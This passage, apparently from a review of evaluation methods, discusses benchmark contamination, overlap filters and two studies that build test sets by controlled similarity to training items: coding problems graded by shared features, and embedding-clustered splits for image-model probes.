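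A long verbatim match is strong evidence of contamination, because two people rarely write the same 50 words independently. Developers can therefore use overlap filters to remove copies. But finding no match is only weak evidence that a corpus is clean, so developers can't use these filters to certify that a benchmark score is free of contamination.

Surface measures are also useful as controls. PAWS controls word overlap so that a model can't succeed by counting shared words, and Devbunova matched the length of her prompts so that the probe couldn't use it. Using a surface feature to rule out an explanation is much less demanding than using it as a proxy for meaning.

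### Ordering test items by what they share with training items

In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative to a single similarity score. They start with 64 programming problems that a model trains on and build test problems that share progressively less with them. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking in two ways, by imitating reference solutions and by reinforcement learning, which rewards programs that work. To make the comparison fair, they chose versions of the two models that solved about 70% of the training problems. The last three columns show the share of problems solved.

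| What the test problem shares with the training problem | Text similarity | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | – | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Everything except the programming language | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| The task and its solution, but with a new story | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Only the type of algorithm | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
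| Nothing by design | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The last two rows have nearly the same text similarity, although all the problems in one share an algorithm type with their training problem and only 17% of those in the other do. A similarity cutoff would have mixed them together. In the second row, text similarity is perfect, but the imitation model loses more than a third of its score.

The problems that were given a new story are semantic duplicates as Spiesberger and colleagues define them. Training a model to imitate the reference solutions did not raise its score on these problems, while reinforcement learning raised it by 14 points. So whether a semantic duplicate inflates a score depends on how the model trains on it, which may also help explain why duplicates had such different effects on MuSR and ZebraLogic.

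The ordering is informative because it comes from known facts about how each problem was made, not from a model's similarity scores. But with 64 problems per row, a difference of a few points may be chance, and the reinforcement-learning model did slightly better on the last row than on the one above it. The method also requires knowing exactly what the model trained on, which a researcher can control when fine-tuning a model but not when testing a company's finished one. It works well for programs because running the code settles whether a retold problem is still the same task, but there is no such check for essays or medical advice.

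### Choosing test items with a model's own embeddings

Researchers can also use embeddings to choose test items that lie far from the training items. This risks circularity, because the selection then depends on the same representation space that the test is meant to assess.

In *Not All Splits Are Equal*, Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict attributes, such as having four legs, from image embeddings of 1,854 kinds of object. If cats are in the training set and dogs in the test set, a probe can do well by recognising mammals. To prevent this, they clustered the objects by their embeddings from Swin-V2, one of the four image models they tested, and put each cluster entirely in the training set or the test set. As a check, they also split the objects by categories that people had assigned, such as "container". They measured how far the probes' performance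 exceeded chance.

| Model | Random split | Split by Swin-V2 clusters | Split by human categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 45.0 | 39.9 | 32.1 |
| CLIP | 43.6 | 38.6 | 33.2 |
| Swin-V2 | 43.2 | 34.3 | 25.1 |
| DINOv3 | 40.0 | 34.3 | 27.1 |

Swin-V2 lost 8.9 points under its own clusters, while the other models lost 5.0 to 5.7. Most of its larger loss seems to reflect a real weakness at carrying attributes over to unfamiliar kinds of object. Circularity would also produce a larger loss, since the split removes exactly the neighbours that Swin-V2's embeddings would have relied on. But Swin-V2 also lost the most under the human categories, 18.1 points compared with 10.4 to 12.9, and its embeddings played no part in that split. Its loss under the clusters was 49% of its loss under the human categories, close to CLIP's 48%, and the lowest share for any model was 40%.

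Without the human categories, nobody could have told the two explanations apart. Repeating the clustering with each of the other three models' embeddings would be an easier check, because a bias towards one model should shift when the clusters come from a different model's embeddings. The search for semantic duplicates has a milder form of the problem. Spiesberger and colleagues used an embedding model separate from Olmo 3, but a duplicate that the embedding model places far from the test item never reaches the judge. A second embedding model might find duplicates the first missed.
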